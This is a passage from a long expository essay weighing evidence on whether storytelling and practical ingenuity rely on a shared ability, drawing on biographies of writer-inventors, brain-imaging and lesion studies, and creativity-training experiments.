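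Scotney and colleagues conclude that creating is much less domain-specific than psychologists usually assume. This conclusion is doubtful because they counted emotions, dreams and, for one writer, bathroom keys as outside influences. Stories are mostly about things other than stories, so nearly anything that inspires one counts as coming from another domain. The example in the instructions, a sonata inspired by a skiing trip, may also have encouraged such answers. And a designer can take an idea from a novel without being able to write one. The results are good evidence that people find material outside their own field, but they reveal little about whether skill carries over.

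### People who did both

Dahl's part in developing the valve is easy to exaggerate. Till's report in *The Lancet*, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Roald Dahl’s Marvelous Medicine* (2010), credits Wade with the design and Dahl and Till with assisting, and the American patent is in Wade's name. Dahl does seem to have enjoyed helping. In *The untold story of Roald Dahl’s Marvellous Medicine*, Solomon (2016) remembers him casually saying, "We invented a valve", and complaining that science had failed to produce "one little clog-proof tube".

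Dahl still contributed a lot. The fullest account is *Marvelous medicine* (2012), by the neurosurgeon Adam Sandler and others, who worked from Dahl's papers. Gutierrez, drawing on that research, reports that Dahl studied the disease, watched Till operate, recruited Wade, put Till in touch with Ransohoff and arranged a grant so that the two surgeons could meet. Surgeons used the valve in more than 3,000 children, though Theo had recovered by the time it was ready. This is strong evidence that a gifted storyteller can see that a device is inadequate and bring together the people who can improve it, but weaker evidence that Dahl could have designed one.

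Dahl also worked on a practical problem that didn't require engineering. In 1965 a stroke left his wife, the actress Patricia Neal, with severe difficulty using language. Dahl and a neighbour, Valerie Eaton Griffith, organised a rota of volunteers to keep her in conversation, which differed from the formal speech therapy of the time. Neal returned to acting, but people often regain some language after a stroke, so her recovery doesn't prove that the rota worked. The rota was still a new approach that used what was available.

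Mark Twain held three American patents, for an adjustable strap for tightening clothes (1871), a scrapbook with pre-glued pages (1873) and a game for remembering historical dates (1885). The scrapbook sold well. In a letter to the Patent Office, Twain wrote that he had thought about the strap on and off for years, then decided one morning to invent it before getting out of bed, and an elastic strap came to mind. While dressing he saw that it had to be adjustable and removable, so he added buttonholes at the ends, and while washing he realised that it would also suit trousers. His account moves from a goal to a candidate and then a constraint. But a rival had applied to patent a similar strap, and Twain was trying to show that the idea was his own, so his account needs the same caution as Poe's.

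Twain was a poor judge of other people's machines. He lost a fortune on James Paige's typesetter, which was extremely complicated and too unreliable to sell. His own inventions were simple household articles, and inventing them was closer to freeing a stuck drawer than to professional engineering.

Nevil Shute combined the two for longer, working as a professional engineer and novelist at the same time. Under his full name, Nevil Shute Norway, he led the team that calculated the stresses in the R100, a British airship designed by Barnes Wallis, and in 1931 he helped to found the aircraft company Airspeed. Its chief designer, Hessell Tiltman, deserves most of the credit for its aircraft, and much of Shute's own work was calculation and management. He published his first novel in 1926, while working on the airship, and later wrote *A Town Like Alice* and *On the Beach*. He left his surname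 off the books because he feared that other engineers would not take a novelist seriously. He drew on his technical knowledge for the plot of *No Highway* (1948), in which an engineer predicts that metal fatigue will break the tail of a new airliner.

*Polymathy Among Nobel Laureates as a Creative Strategy* (Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein, 2022) includes the Norwegian explorer Fridtjof Nansen among its cases. Nansen wanted a ship that could freeze into the Arctic ice and drift with it. The shipbuilder Colin Archer turned the idea into the *Fram*, whose rounded hull let the ice push it upwards instead of crushing it. Nansen also improved other expedition equipment. His books about his expeditions made him famous. They required narrative skill, but he didn't have to invent the events.

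### Eminent scientists and the arts

Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein argue that people who did both are common among the most creative. They searched biographical sources on all 773 people who won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2008. Winners with lasting interests in at least two of seven areas outnumbered those with one by two to one in physics and in medicine, and by nineteen to one in economics. Ronald Ross, who won the prize for his work on malaria, was also a poet and novelist. The Root-Bernsteins think many laureates cultivated several interests on purpose, because it helped them notice unusual problems and carry techniques from one field to another. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Robert Root-Bernstein has also found that scientists who take part in more arts over a long period produce more papers and inventions and win more awards.

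However, few people reach the top of two fields. Kaufman and Baer attribute this to the time required, about ten years for each field. They give the example of the film director Steven Spielberg, who was making home movies at about 15 and whose first significant film, *Duel*, came out ten years later.

These findings are compatible because they concern different levels of achievement. A physicist who writes poems at weekends counts as a polymath for Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein, but may be a mediocre poet. The seven areas also include sports and nature activities, so a laureate who gardened and climbed mountains could qualify without writing any fiction. According to The Scientist's *A rare glimpse into the artistic world of eminent scientists*, much of the art in Robert Root-Bernstein's latest book had stayed in archives and private collections, so few critics can have judged it.

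The careers of Shute and Dahl also suggest two ways around the ten-year rule. Shute learned both trades at once, writing in his spare time, and Dahl worked with people who already had years of experience. The rule therefore explains the shortage of people who are eminent in two fields on their own better than it would explain a shortage of good storytellers who also solve practical problems.

Several things could explain why laureates have more interests than other scientists. Practising an art may help with science, as Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein believe. But they acknowledge that laureates also had better access to education, and families that can pay for good schools can often pay for music lessons too. Energetic people may do more of everything. Biographers also look into the hobbies of Nobel Prize winners far more thoroughly than those of ordinary chemists. These explanations could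 all be partly true, and only the first depends on art improving scientific work.

Shute's career is enough to show that one person can be good at both storytelling and practical work. Collecting more careers like his can't show that the two abilities tend to go together, because people choose these cases for having both. They would find such cases whether the abilities go together, are unrelated or conflict slightly. To tell these possibilities apart, we would also have to count the good storytellers who lack practical skill and the ingenious people who tell dull stories. Dahl's work on the valve attracts attention because he was a famous writer. Wade and Till may have told excellent stories too, but biographers had little reason to find out.

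Studying only well-known people can also produce the opposite error. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 tell good stories, 100 are good at solving practical problems, and the abilities are unrelated, so that 10 people have both. If people become known for having either one, 190 will be known: 90 for stories alone, 90 for practical ingenuity alone and 10 for both. Among them, only 10 of the 100 good storytellers are ingenious, but all 90 of those who don't tell good stories are, because ingenuity is what made them known. A researcher who looked only at these 190 people would wrongly conclude that storytelling and practical ingenuity work against each other.

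## Brain imaging and the effects of brain damage or developmental conditions

Biographies can't show whether Dahl used the same mental processes to invent a murder weapon for a story as he did to help develop a valve. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by scanning people's brains while they make up stories or think of designs, and by testing people in whom brain damage or a genetic condition has affected some abilities more than others.

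### What a scan can show

Most of the scanning studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. When part of the brain works harder, more oxygen-rich blood flows to it. Participants do a creative task and a comparison task, such as writing a story and copying a text, and researchers look for regions that are more active during the creative one. They also measure connectivity, or how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together.

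Telling a story and repairing something could activate the same brain region without depending on one ability. The smallest area a scanner can distinguish usually contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, which may do different things in different tasks. The shared activity may also come from something that most difficult tasks require. *Meta-analysis of fMRI studies related to mathematical creativity* (Li and Kim, 2025) found that two regions of the left frontal lobe were active in both mathematical and creative tasks. Li and Kim link these regions partly to working memory, which people also need for routine tasks such as adding up a bill.

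Differences in brain activity can mislead too. Someone improvising on a piano presses keys and hears notes, which affects the scan whether or not the music is original. Scans also usually show a group average, so they reveal little about why some people do better than others.

### Stories and designs in the scanner

Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of semantic control underlying generative storytelling*, gave 24 people three words at a time and asked them to make up a story containing all three. Each person invented eight ordinary stories, eight creative ones and eight random ones. They planned each story silently before telling it, so that speech movements wouldn't disturb the measurements. Patterns of activity in frontal, temporal and parietal regions distinguished the creative stories from both other kinds. The random stories are useful because comparing creative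 stories only with ordinary ones may measure novelty without fitness for purpose.

Earlier researchers disagreed about which brain regions matter. According to *Neural correlates of verbal creativity*, one team found that inventing difficult stories activated left parietal and temporal regions, while another, which scanned only eight people, found activity in the right prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

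The table shows some typical studies of stories, designs and object uses. These studies come from *Mapping the artistic brain* (Chen, Beaty and Qiu, 2020), *Where do bright ideas occur in our brain?* (Boccia, Piccardi and colleagues, 2015) and *Brain plasticity in response to artistic and non-artistic training*.

| Creative task | Comparison task | People |
|---|---|---|
| Making up a creative story | Making up an uncreative story | 8 |
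| Planning and writing a story | Copying a text | 28 |
| Designing a new pen | Counting | 40 |
| Combining three shapes into a new object | Putting a cut-up shape back together | 13 |
| Thinking of new uses for objects | Naming typical features of objects | 25 |

These results are hard to compare because the studies used different comparison tasks. Designing a pen differs from counting in almost every way, so contrasting scans of the two will show much besides creativity. Copying a text already involves much of what writing one does, so that contrast will show fewer differences in brain activity. None of these studies had the same people both make up stories and solve practical problems.

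Chen and colleagues combined 15 studies of musical improvisation (291 people), ten of drawing (252) and seven of literary work (199). They found three frontal regions that were active in all three domains. They suggest that these regions help people to plan sequences of actions, keep a goal in mind and suppress obvious responses, all of which would also help someone free the jammed drawer.

The comparison of drawing with literary work comes closest to comparing practical ingenuity with storytelling, because the "drawing" studies included the pen and shape tasks. It found no significant differences between the two, as we would expect if both rely on a common system, but with so few studies it could easily have missed a real difference. Three of the seven literary studies also involved metaphors or poems instead of stories.

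Boccia and colleagues analysed 45 experiments with 1,007 participants and reached a different conclusion. They mapped musical, verbal and visuo-spatial creativity separately and concluded that each depends on different brain regions. But they counted story writing, thinking of uses for objects and coming up with inventive ideas as verbal creativity, so their verbal map combines storytelling and practical ingenuity, the two abilities we would need to compare.

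### Artists and scientists

The psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen compared the brain activity of very gifted artists and scientists. Her *A Journey into Chaos* describes three tasks done in the scanner: associating words, associating pictures and detecting patterns. The creative people had stronger activity than the controls in the regions that each task used, and the artists' activity was much like the scientists'. In *Creativity in art and science*, Andreasen and Ramchandran (2012) concluded that the association cortices of artists and scientists, which combine information from the senses and memory, "respond in similar ways".

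Andreasen wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2014 that the study had so far examined only 13 creative people and 13 controls. If seven of the 13 creative people were artists and six were scientists, the two groups would have to differ by about 1.7 standard deviations, a very large difference, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The tasks also didn't require the artists to create art or the scientists to solve a scientific problem, so the groups could have used similar brain regions for word association but different ones for their own work.

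In *Different brain structures associated with artistic and scientific creativity*, Shi, Cao and colleagues (2017) studied a much larger sample of 356 young adults, who reported their achievements on the Creative Achievement Questionnaire. People with more artistic achievements had less grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex and the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. People with more scientific achievements had more grey matter in a left frontal region and a left visual region.

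These results are weaker evidence of separate abilities than they look. Grey matter accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in achievement at any point in the brain. Shi and colleagues also analysed art and science separately, so a region can be significantly related to one and not the other even when the two correlations are nearly the same, with one just above the significance threshold and the other just below. Practising an art or a science may itself change the brain.

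### A common creativity circuit

In *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease*, Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why different creative tasks activate different parts of the brain. They collected 415 points of activity, scattered across the brain, from 36 fMRI studies with 857 participants. The tasks included music, drawing, writing and divergent thinking. They then used scans of 1,000 other people at rest to work out which regions were connected with each study's points. In 86% of the studies, some of the points belonged to the same circuit. Activity in this circuit tends to fall when activity rises in the right frontal pole, an area just behind the forehead.

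Kutsche and colleagues then compared the circuit with the injuries of 56 patients who had taken creativity tests. Patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe did worst, and their injuries overlapped with the circuit. Those with damage to the frontal pole were the least impaired. The researchers speculate that the frontal pole normally suppresses creativity, perhaps by making people censor their own ideas.

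Neuroscientists now disagree about whether this way of mapping circuits works. According to van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, it produces much the same map whatever data researchers put into it. The method starts with a table, C, that gives the strength of the connection between every pair of brain regions, with one row for each region. For each injury or point of activity, it selects the matching row, and then it adds up the selected rows:

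map = sum of the rows of (M × C)

Here M records which regions each patient or study contributes. If the selected rows come from all over the table, their sum will resemble the sum of the whole table, which is the same for every condition. With 20 to 25 scattered injuries, the two sums already correlate at more than 0.62. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also re-examined 102 published maps for conditions as different as migraine, insomnia and addiction, and found that the frontal pole was among the regions that appeared most often.

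Michael Fox, who helped develop the method and is the senior author of the creativity study, disputes the criticism. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Fox and a colleague, Shan Siddiqi, think researchers can solve the problem by checking that a map is specific to the condition they are studying. Kutsche and colleagues checked their circuit against random points and 150 studies of working memory, and the frontal pole still stood out. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every map from one table. The evidence for the circuit is therefore uncertain.

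### A shared way of judging ideas

Battistello, Moreno-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking*, used behavioural tests to look for a shared mental process rather than a shared brain region. They asked 73 French-speaking adults to give an associated word for each of 30 words, a use for each of 30 named objects and a drawing to complete each of 30 abstract shapes. Participants first gave whatever response came to mind, then repeated the tasks while trying to be creative. A creative use for a knife, for example, might be as a mirror.

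Participants then rated their own responses, along with some that the researchers supplied, from 0 to 100 for originality, for suitability and for how much they liked them. The researchers tested 12 formulas for predicting liking from the other two ratings. This one worked best:

liking = (α × originality^δ + (1 − α) × suitability^δ)^(1/δ)

The weight α measures how much a person cares about originality compared with suitability. If δ is 1, liking is a weighted average of the two, and if δ is lower, the person prefers ideas that balance them. On average, α was 0.44 and δ was 0.67. With those values, an idea that scores 50 on both gets a liking of 50, but one that scores 90 for originality and 10 for suitability gets only about 39, compared with about 45 under a weighted average. So people mark down a bizarre suggestion that fails to open the drawer, as the standard definition of creativity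 implies they should.

The same formula fitted all three tasks better than separate formulas did, and the best model gave each person the same α and δ in every task. In all three tasks, people were quicker to come up with the creative responses they later liked more. This is good evidence that people weigh originality against suitability in much the same way whether they are judging words, uses or drawings.

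Battistello and colleagues didn't include stories, however. Using the same formula also doesn't make someone equally good at every task, because the formula starts from people's own ratings of suitability. Someone who knows nothing about drawers may rate a useless idea as highly suitable, then weigh that rating against originality exactly as an expert would. The study didn't test whether people produce ideas in the same way across domains, and Battistello and colleagues think producing ideas probably depends more on domain knowledge.

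### Severe aphasia

The effects of brain damage can show more directly whether two abilities are separate. Aphasia is a loss of language that usually follows damage to the left side of the brain. People with the most severe forms can't put a sentence together, so they can't tell a story in words.

In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia who had lost most of their grammar. The men had trouble working out who did what to whom in sentences that still make sense when the two are swapped. But they could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and solve problems with brackets, where the grouping of numbers matters much as the grouping of words does in a sentence. Imaging studies had linked calculation to some of the regions people use for language, so the result also shows why activity in a region during a task doesn't prove that the task depends on that region.

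These findings do not show that the men had lost narrative skill and kept practical ingenuity. Arithmetic is a poor measure of ingenuity, and although the men had lost the means of telling a story, they may still have been able to imagine one.

Other evidence suggests that much of what goes into a story can survive aphasia. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who could reason about causes and understand that other people had false beliefs. The plot of "Lamb to the Slaughter" depends on both. In 2011 Roel Willems and colleagues found that four people with severe aphasia could still work out how to communicate a message to a partner without words. People with milder aphasia can often tell a simple story. In 1981 Hanna Ulatowska and colleagues reported that ten such people told shorter and simpler stories than healthy people did, but that the stories were still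 well structured.

People can also lose the ability to organise a story while still speaking fluently. In 2006 Sharon Ash and colleagues asked people with frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal and temporal lobes, to tell the story in a wordless picture book. Some who had no aphasia still couldn't connect the events or convey the point of the story. Narrative skill therefore requires more than language, so a language test alone measures it poorly.

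Damage to language areas may even be associated with greater originality in other tasks. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* describes a study in which patients with damage to certain left-hemisphere regions, including some used for language, had higher originality scores. Damage to the right medial prefrontal cortex severely reduced originality. De Souza, Guimarães and colleagues (2014), in *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind*, note that people with frontal damage often do worse on creativity tests, although some produce more art. This may reflect weaker inhibitions or more free time, and it isn't evidence that they have become better at solving practical problems.

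### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome seems to show the opposite pattern, good storytelling with poor practical skills. People with this rare genetic condition lack one copy of about two dozen genes on chromosome 7. Most have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, are unusually sociable and have great difficulty with spatial tasks, such as copying a pattern with coloured blocks.

The contrast looked striking in the early accounts by Ursula Bellugi and colleagues. They asked an 18-year-old with an IQ of 49 to draw an elephant and describe one. The drawing was a set of disconnected parts that few people would recognise, but the description included "ears that can blow in the wind". In 1990 Judy Reilly, Edward Klima and Bellugi had adolescents tell the story of *Frog, Where Are You?*, a wordless picture book about a boy and a dog looking for a lost frog. Those with Williams syndrome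 told it much more expressively than adolescents of similar age and IQ with Down syndrome, changing their voices, adding sound effects and using exclamations to hold the listener's attention.

Later researchers pointed out that this comparison made people with Williams syndrome look better at language than they were, because Down syndrome affects language more than other abilities. In 2004 Reilly and colleagues used the same book to compare 36 children with Williams syndrome with other groups. The children with Williams syndrome made about as many grammatical errors as children with a specific language impairment, whose general intelligence was normal. Their stories were lively, but less well structured than those of typically developing children. Jon Brock reviewed the wider evidence in 2007 and found little sign that people with Williams syndrome had better grammar or conversational skills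 than their nonverbal ability would predict, though they did relatively well on tests of understanding single words.

Holding a listener's attention is part of storytelling, and people with Williams syndrome often do it well. But the frog story, a wordless picture book that participants narrate, doesn't test whether they can invent a plot, because the pictures supply the events. We can conclude only that one part of narrative skill can be strong in people whose spatial skills are poor.

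Spatial tests also measure only part of practical ingenuity. In *Domain-Specificity of Creativity*, Palmiero, Nori and colleagues (2015) had 50 students combine simple shapes into inventions, such as tools or furniture. The students also took a test in which they imagined unfolding a piece of paper with holes punched in it. Scores on the paper test correlated at 0.41 with the originality of the inventions and at 0.30 with their practicality, which means the scores accounted for only 17% and 9% of the variation. Copying block patterns badly doesn't show that people with Williams syndrome can't find new ways to solve everyday problems, though they may well find mechanical problems harder than others do.

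### Unfamiliar tools and a new laboratory

Some neuropsychologists have used tasks much closer to the drawer problem. In 1999 John Hodges, Josef Spatt and Karalyn Patterson asked three patients to choose and use tools they had never seen. Two had semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean and what objects are. They did poorly on questions about familiar objects but chose and used the new tools without difficulty. The third patient, who had damage to both parietal lobes, knew what familiar objects were for but was poor at choosing the new tools.

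This is a double dissociation between knowing about objects and solving mechanical problems. It doesn't show whether storytelling is also separate from mechanical problem solving, because Hodges and colleagues didn't report how well their three patients could tell stories. Ash and colleagues found that people with semantic dementia had trouble telling the picture-book story, but these were different patients, and their difficulty was in finding the words.

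In an even more realistic test, described in 2000, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman asked an experienced architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex to redesign their laboratory. He still had his professional knowledge and used it well to analyse the problem. But he didn't begin a preliminary design until two-thirds of the way through the session, and he produced only three fragments, which he never developed. Another architect of similar age and education didn't have this difficulty. The injured architect had lost much of his ability to find a new practical solution, but the researchers didn't ask him to make up a story.

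No one appears to have shown a true double dissociation between narrative skill and practical ingenuity. Good evidence shows that each can fail in someone who keeps many other abilities, but researchers have rarely tested both in the same patient. The architect, for example, might or might not have been able to tell a coherent story.

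## Whether practice at one improves the other

If practice at storytelling also makes people better at practical problems, the two must have something in common, even if it is only confidence. Correlations between the two abilities can come from intelligence, schooling or free time. Training experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people to courses at random. If people who took a storytelling course then free more jammed drawers than people who took another course, the only likely explanations are the course itself and chance.

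A complete experiment would train one group in storytelling, another in solving practical problems and a third in neither, then test everyone on both. Researchers have mostly tested narrower transfer, such as from one kind of writing to another or from one kind of puzzle to another.

### From poems to stories

Baer (1996), in *The Effects of Task-Specific Divergent-Thinking Training*, worked with all 157 seventh-graders at a New Jersey school, which had randomly assigned them to two English teachers. Baer trained one teacher's 79 pupils twice a week for four weeks. These pupils looked for words that rhymed or began with the same sound, words that could stand for something else, and descriptions that would bring other things to mind. The other 78 had their usual lessons. Both groups then wrote a poem and a story, and published writers who didn't know the pupils rated each piece for creativity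 from 1 to 5.

The trained pupils' poems scored 3.00 on average and the untrained pupils' poems 2.21. For stories, the averages were 2.85 and 2.54. Baer's test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.98 points, so the training raised scores by about 0.81 standard deviations for poems and 0.32 for stories. The average trained pupil therefore wrote a more creative poem than about 79% of the untrained pupils and a more creative story than about 63%.

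*Content Matters* (Baer, 2017) simplifies the result to a claim that the training did not lead pupils to write more creative stories, which overstates the finding. The difference for stories only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the data are compatible with any effect from about zero to 0.6. The study does show that the training helped more with poems than with stories, because the gap between the two effects was significant. Taken at face value, the gain for stories was about 40% as large as for poems.

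The trained pupils all had one teacher and the others all had another, so some or all of the gain in stories may have come from the teacher rather than the training. A better teacher would probably have improved both kinds of writing, so the difference in teachers is less likely to explain the extra gain in poems. But the exercises also taught pupils what goes into a poem, and neither teacher had set many poems, if any. The trained pupils may therefore have learned about rhyme and metaphor rather than become better at producing ideas. Either way, what they learned helped more with poems than with stories.

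### Alligators and swings

An earlier experiment comes a little closer to practical ingenuity. Baer (1994), in *Divergent thinking is not a general trait*, taught two classes of second-graders, 41 children in all, for about an hour a day, four days a week, for four weeks. One class did divergent-thinking exercises on many subjects. In one exercise, the children thought of as many ways as they could to put a sick alligator in a refrigerator so that a vet could cool it down quickly. The other class solved mathematical and practical problems set in stories. For example, they helped a boy plan a backyard swing, which meant finding a way to measure the height of a branch.

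The table shows how experts rated the children's work afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, calculated from Baer's figures.

| Task | Divergent-thinking class | Story-problem class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a story from a picture book | 3.40 | 2.86 | 0.68 |
| Writing a story | 3.20 | 2.35 | 0.96 |
| Writing a poem | 3.26 | 2.16 | 1.25 |
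| Writing a mathematical word problem | 2.82 | 3.04 | −0.25 |
| Making a collage | 3.12 | 2.96 | 0.21 |

Each class had only about 20 children, so each difference is uncertain by roughly 0.6 in either direction. The training may have helped with collages more than the table suggests, because six months earlier the divergent-thinking class had made less creative collages than the other class.

The better stories may not show transfer from practical ingenuity to storytelling. Getting an alligator into a refrigerator is a practical problem of a sort, but the children followed the rules of brainstorming, which ask for many ideas and forbid judging them, so they practised inventing solutions without having to find one that worked. Some of the course's exercises, which came from four collections, may also have been close to storytelling already. Baer's explanation is that varied exercises train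 many narrow skills at once, which would make a broad course appear to improve one general skill.

Baer supports this explanation with the correlations between tasks. In the trained class they ranged from −0.20 to 0.19, and none was significant, so Baer concluded that no single skill could have produced the gains. That doesn't follow, because if the course had given every child the same extra amount of a general skill, all the scores would have risen without changing the correlations. The experiment also can't show whether planning Willy's swing improved the other class's stories, because there was no third class without special lessons.

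### From one kind of puzzle to another

In 2004 Gayle Dow and Richard Mayer tested whether training carries over between verbal and spatial insight problems. In one well-known verbal problem, a man has married twenty women in the same town. All are alive, he has never divorced, and he has broken no law. (He is a minister who conducted their weddings.) A well-known spatial problem is to draw four straight lines through nine dots arranged in a square, without lifting the pencil. Most people fail because they assume the lines must stay inside the square.

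Dow and Mayer taught some students to solve verbal problems by looking for a misleading word, defining the key words and working out what they could mean in context. They taught others to solve spatial problems by noticing limits they had imposed on themselves. Spatial training helped students with new spatial problems but not with verbal ones. Verbal training did not improve performance even on verbal problems, although Baer reports that it worked. The study therefore can't show whether improvement on verbal problems carries over to spatial ones.

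The benefits of training can be narrow even within spatial puzzles. In 2004, Trina Kershaw and Stellan Ohlsson had people practise turning a line at a point where there was no dot, the crucial move in the nine-dot problem. This raised the solution rate from 7% to 40%, so most people still failed after practising part of the answer.

These results don't show that the abilities are separate, because people who are good at one skill can tend to be good at another even if practicing one doesn't improve the other, as with the piano and the trumpet. In He and Wong's study, for example, students who were good at verbal insight problems were usually good at figural ones too. In *The Cognitive–Creative Profiles of Insightful Problem Solvers*, Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin found that 95% of the people who solved spatial problems also solved verbal ones. Many who solved verbal problems failed at spatial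 ones, perhaps because the verbal problems were easier.

Practice can also help people solve problems similar to the drawer problem. Jacobs and Dominowski (1981), in *Learning to solve insight problems*, gave 56 students seven problems, each of which required using an object in a new way. The students improved moderately from problem to problem, though each one was different. They may have learned to look past an object's usual purpose, which would help with the paint roller and the ice cube tray. The experiment did not include any writing, so it did not test whether this practice would also help them invent a plot.

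### Taking a solution from a story

Stories can help people with practical problems without making them better storytellers. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published experiments in which people read a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead to the fortress, but the dictator has mined them so that small groups can pass safely and a large force would set off the explosives. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together.

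The participants then tried to solve a medical problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

About 10% of people found this solution without reading the story. About 30% found it after reading the story, and about 75% did when the researchers also told them the story might help. The hint didn't explain how to apply the general's plan. So most people could use the plan, but fewer than half of them thought of it without the hint.

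Greg Perfetto and colleagues found something similar in 1983 with verbal puzzles, including the one about the man and the twenty women. They gave some people clues beforehand, such as the fact that a minister marries several people each week. People who knew the clues were relevant solved 54% of the puzzles. Those who read the same clues without knowing this solved 29%, and people without clues solved 19%.

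These experiments don't test narrative skill. Gick and Holyoak supplied the story, and the useful part was the general's plan, which a dull summary would also have contained. The results suggest that knowing a relevant plot often isn't enough, because people fail to see that it applies. So even if good storytellers know more plots to borrow plans from, they may not use them. To find out whether storytellers are better at noticing when a plot applies, researchers would have to measure how well people write and then give them problems like the tumour problem without a hint.

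### A course based on narrative

Fletcher, who argues that people use the same skill to invent stories and to plan actions, has tried to put the theory to practical use. Fletcher and Benveniste (2022), in *A new method for training creativity*, describe a course for army officers, business executives and graduate students. It uses three techniques that they take from literature:

- World building means picking out something unusual in one's surroundings and asking what new threats or opportunities it might bring.
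- Perspective shifting means solving a problem with someone else's motive. In one session, an executive suggested improving service at a chain of 300 car workshops by decentralising the work, and a partner then applied the same reasoning to a hedge fund.
- Action generating means putting a person in an unfamiliar setting and imagining what they would do. Students considered, for instance, how the former PepsiCo chief executive Indra Nooyi might run the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

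The 2022 article has no comparison group and no results. Fletcher and Benveniste explain that the course was still at the pilot stage, and instead offer endorsements from military trainers, executives and professors. They planned randomised trials, led by Richard McConnell of the US Army's Command and General Staff College, with more than 600 Army majors in 2022 and 2023. By January 2025, Fletcher and Benveniste were describing the approach in *Narrative Creativity* as having "proved effective" with executives, engineers, doctors and children as young as eight. Endorsements can't establish effectiveness, because people often enjoy courses that don't improve their work.

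The measure Fletcher and Benveniste propose would not test whether a solution works, either. Experts would say how certain they are that an original action will succeed, and uncertainty would count as a sign of creativity, on the grounds that experts tend to favour ideas that have succeeded before. But an expert may doubt a plan because it is new or because it is bad. Someone who proposes opening the drawer with pyjamas could score well even if the drawer stayed shut. This fits Fletcher and Benveniste's definitions of creativity as experimental action and innovation as creativity that succeeds. A test of practical ingenuity would have to try the solutions out.

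Even a successful trial might not show transfer from storytelling. The executives practised on business problems, which could have made them better at such problems even if the narrative techniques had no effect. A more informative trial would give another group the same problems and as much time, but without the narrative techniques. Testing storytelling itself would require a third group that wrote stories and never discussed business.

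### How much creativity courses help

*The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) combined 169 studies with control groups from five decades. On average, training improved creative performance by 0.53 standard deviations. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful results and leave out failures, lowered the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.32. At 0.30, the average trained person does better than about 62% of untrained people, compared with about 70% at 0.53.

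Small studies make publication bias worse. The median study in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* had 53 participants, and fewer than 10% of the studies had enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably. With 53 people in two roughly equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.30, a study of that size can get a significant result only if it greatly overestimates the effect.

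Even 0.30 may be too high, because the correction for publication bias doesn't remove errors from weak designs. Researchers often assign whole classes to a course but analyse the results as if they had assigned each pupil separately. Many give the control group nothing special to do, so the novelty of the course may account for part of the improvement. Some don't test people beforehand. Sio and Lortie-Forgues think such problems probably inflated their average, and found little sign that methods had improved over time. Baer's poetry experiment has similar weaknesses, since he trained whole classes and compared them with pupils who had ordinary lessons.

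In *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, however, Haase and colleagues (2023) report an effect of 0.66 for complex training courses and find no evidence of publication bias. But more than half of the studies they reviewed tested something other than training, such as drugs. Sio and Lortie-Forgues's lower figure seems a safer estimate for courses, partly because they included 48 unpublished studies. Bonetto, Arciszewski and colleagues (2024) conclude that training in scientific creativity is also less effective than it looks.

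An average effect doesn't measure how far the benefit spreads, because it combines results from tests that resemble the training with results from tests that don't. Baer relies on an earlier review, by Ginamarie Scott and colleagues in 2004, which found larger effects when courses used realistic exercises from the field in question (r = 0.31). He takes this to mean that training works only within a domain. But according to Sio and Lortie-Forgues, the same review found that effects were no larger on tests that resembled the training than on tests that didn't. That is hard to reconcile with Baer's reading, although the review predates better methods of dealing with publication bias.

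### Lessons in the arts

Arts lessons last longer than most creativity courses, and schools often justify them by their supposed benefits elsewhere. *Art for Art's Sake?*, a 2013 OECD report by Ellen Winner, Thalia Goldstein and Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, reviewed the evidence for these benefits. Its clearest result involving stories comes from classroom drama. Children who act out stories get better at reading and at understanding stories, including ones they haven't acted out, so the benefit carries over from one use of stories to another.

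The reviewers found much less evidence that the arts make people more creative in other fields. A few studies of theatre and dance had encouraging results, but they were too few to support a firm conclusion. One experiment suggested that learning to look closely at works of art helped children observe scientific images. Here too the two skills are similar, since both involve careful looking.

Comparisons without random assignment are easy to misread. American students who take more arts courses get higher SAT scores, but the review describes the opposite pattern in Britain, where pupils who took more arts subjects did worse in national exams. Arts lessons are unlikely to have opposite effects on ability in the two countries. A better explanation is that different kinds of pupil choose the arts in each country, or that schools advise different pupils to take them.

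A later experiment in Houston avoided this problem. Daniel Bowen and Brian Kisida studied 42 schools with more than 10,000 pupils, using a lottery to decide which schools received extra arts programmes. Pupils at the chosen schools scored 0.13 standard deviations higher in writing. This is good evidence that arts education can improve schoolwork outside the arts, but a school writing test measures more than storytelling, and the programmes mixed theatre, music, dance and visual art. Bowen and Kisida did not measure practical ingenuity.

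### Could a shared ability take years to develop?

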